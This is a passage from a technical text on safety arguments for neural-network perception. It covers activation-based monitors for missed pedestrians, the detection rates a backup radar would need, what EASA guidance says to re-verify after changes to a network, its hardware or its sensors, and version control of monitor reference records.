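| Response to an alarm | The car slows to 10 km/h until the alarm ends | Tests of the brakes and of other road users' reactions |
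| Remaining doubt | Some missed pedestrians produce normal activations | A second sensor and reports from operation |

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of 500 encounters, or 20 in 10,000. The monitor would have to catch 95% of these misses to meet the requirement alone. That is far beyond most of the results in earlier sections. SelfChecker caught about 60% of wrong answers on average, and the activation boxes in the runway experiment caught only 20%. The car therefore needs another way to notice the pedestrian, such as radar:

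| Protection | Missed pedestrians with no reaction, per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Detector only | 20 |
| Monitor catches 60% of misses | 8 |
| Radar catches 90% of the remaining misses | 0.8 |
| Radar catches only 80% of the remaining misses | 1.6 |

The argument succeeds at 0.8 and fails at 1.6, so it depends on how well the radar works when both the detector and the monitor have failed. Engineers can't assume the radar's overall detection rate applies in those cases, because a child partly hidden behind a parked car may be difficult for all three. Engineers need to test exactly these cases, and no measurement of the network's activations can replace those tests.

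The monitor's 60% detection rate is also uncertain. Engineers need about 50,000 independent encounters to observe 100 missed pedestrians. If the monitor catches 60 of those 100 misses, its true detection rate could still be about 50%. The result would then rise from 0.8 to 1.0, leaving no margin for uncertainty about the radar and the detector.

An alarm counts only if it comes early enough. Slowing from 50 to 10 km/h at a moderate 4 m/s² takes about 23 metres, and waiting for three alarms in a row adds almost another metre. The test must therefore record the distance from the pedestrian at each alarm, because an alarm at 15 metres would be correct but too late.

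The choice of response also affects how many false alarms are acceptable. Hard braking would shorten the stopping distance but increase the danger from cars behind. A gentler response is safer when the alarm is false, but it requires earlier detection. Engineers have to settle this tradeoff with track and traffic tests before they can set the monitor's threshold.

This argument covers only missed pedestrians on working hardware. Bit flips need a separate argument, such as the one by Geissler and colleagues, and the installed network has to match the tested one closely enough for the monitor's results to apply. Concept tests can add evidence about the detector's internal logic, but they do not reduce the number of encounters engineers need to test.

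### What to repeat after a change

A change to the network, its hardware or its surroundings can invalidate part of the safety argument. EASA lists the objectives that apply again after each of four kinds of change. The last column follows from how engineers build reference records, which EASA's guidance does not mention.

| Change | Main work to repeat under the guidance | Reference record |
|---|---|---|
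| Use in a new place, such as another airport | Collect and label data, check training results, verify both versions | Add inputs from the new place and reset thresholds |
| New task | Almost everything | Build a new record |
| New training software | Training and verification of both versions, without new data | Build a new record if the weights change |
| New target hardware | Implementation and verification of the installed network | Compare the monitored layers and rebuild if they differ too much |

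After every change, developers also have to confirm that the data are still appropriate and that all verification is complete.

Retraining requires a new record even if the outputs stay the same, because the neurons may take on different roles. Suppose retraining swaps h1 and h2 in the example network, along with their output weights, so that every input still gives the same answer. The input (1.0, 0.2) now has the activations (0.2, 0.8, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.2, 0), so it falls outside the old box, as do the other two training inputs. A monitor that checks only on-off patterns would raise no alarm, because the pattern is still 110, and engineers might not notice that the record was out of date.

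Engineers sometimes retrain only the later layers and leave the earlier ones fixed. EASA describes this as common when developers adapt a network to a related task. The fixed layers still give the same activations for the same inputs, so their old records remain accurate for those inputs, but the records for the retrained layers are out of date. The new task may also involve different inputs, in which case even the fixed layers need new data and thresholds.

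Recompilation doesn't change the weights, but engineers should repeat the layer-by-layer comparison, this time between the old and new versions, because a tiny rounding difference can push a value past the limit of a box that has no margin. A small margin solves this, but engineers then have to check that any proof based on the box still holds. They also need to measure the monitor's running time again.

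A different camera can change the ODD even if the car drives on the same roads, although a new sensor is not one of the four changes. EASA gives a camera's brightness, contrast and blur as examples of ODD parameters, and it requires tests with the installed network connected to its sensors.

Suppose a new sensor in the example network reads x2 too high by 0.1. The three training inputs become (1.0, 0.3), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.4). All three remain in class A, but the last two fall outside the box because h1 drops to 0.4. Engineers could subtract 0.1 from the reading, which would restore the old activations. If the difference between the sensors is more complicated, they need new recordings to rebuild the record, reset the threshold and test the monitor. They also have to test the network, since its accuracy may have fallen.

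### Keeping records under version control

EASA asks developers to control versions of everything they produce during development. They should identify each item, approve changes, keep old versions and be able to reproduce results. The guidance specifically includes the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. A reference record depends on all of these, so it makes sense to manage it in the same way. The stored entry should contain:

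- the exact versions of the trained and installed networks
- the inputs used to build the record, and any that engineers left out
- the monitored layer, the order of its neurons and its number format
- the program that built the record and its settings, such as clusters and margins
- the threshold, the data used to set it and the test results

A checksum can prevent the monitor from using a record that doesn't match the installed network. When the system starts, it calculates a short code from the network's file and compares it with the code stored in the record. If the codes differ, the monitor should report that it is unavailable. This would catch the swapped neurons in the earlier example, which the pattern check missed. An update should install the network and its record together, and reverting to an older version should restore both.

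Such records can be difficult to build for a purchased network, because the supplier may not provide the training data or may deliver a compiled program that hides the activations. EASA still asks for independent test data and verification on the target hardware, but engineers may have to monitor the network's inputs and outputs instead of its hidden layers.

Data collected during operation can be added to the record. EASA expects developers to look for drift, a gradual departure of the inputs from the assumptions behind the ODD. A rising alarm rate may be an early sign of drift, for example after a city installs new street lights. It may also be caused by a dirty lens, in which case adding the new data to the record would suppress a useful warning.

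Engineers should find the cause of an alarm and confirm the correct answer before they add an input to the monitor's record. Each addition makes the monitor accept more inputs, so they must remeasure its detection rate on separate data. EASA does not currently accept networks that continue to learn during operation. Automatically adding to the record after every alarm would create a similar problem, because the monitor in use would no longer be the one engineers had tested.
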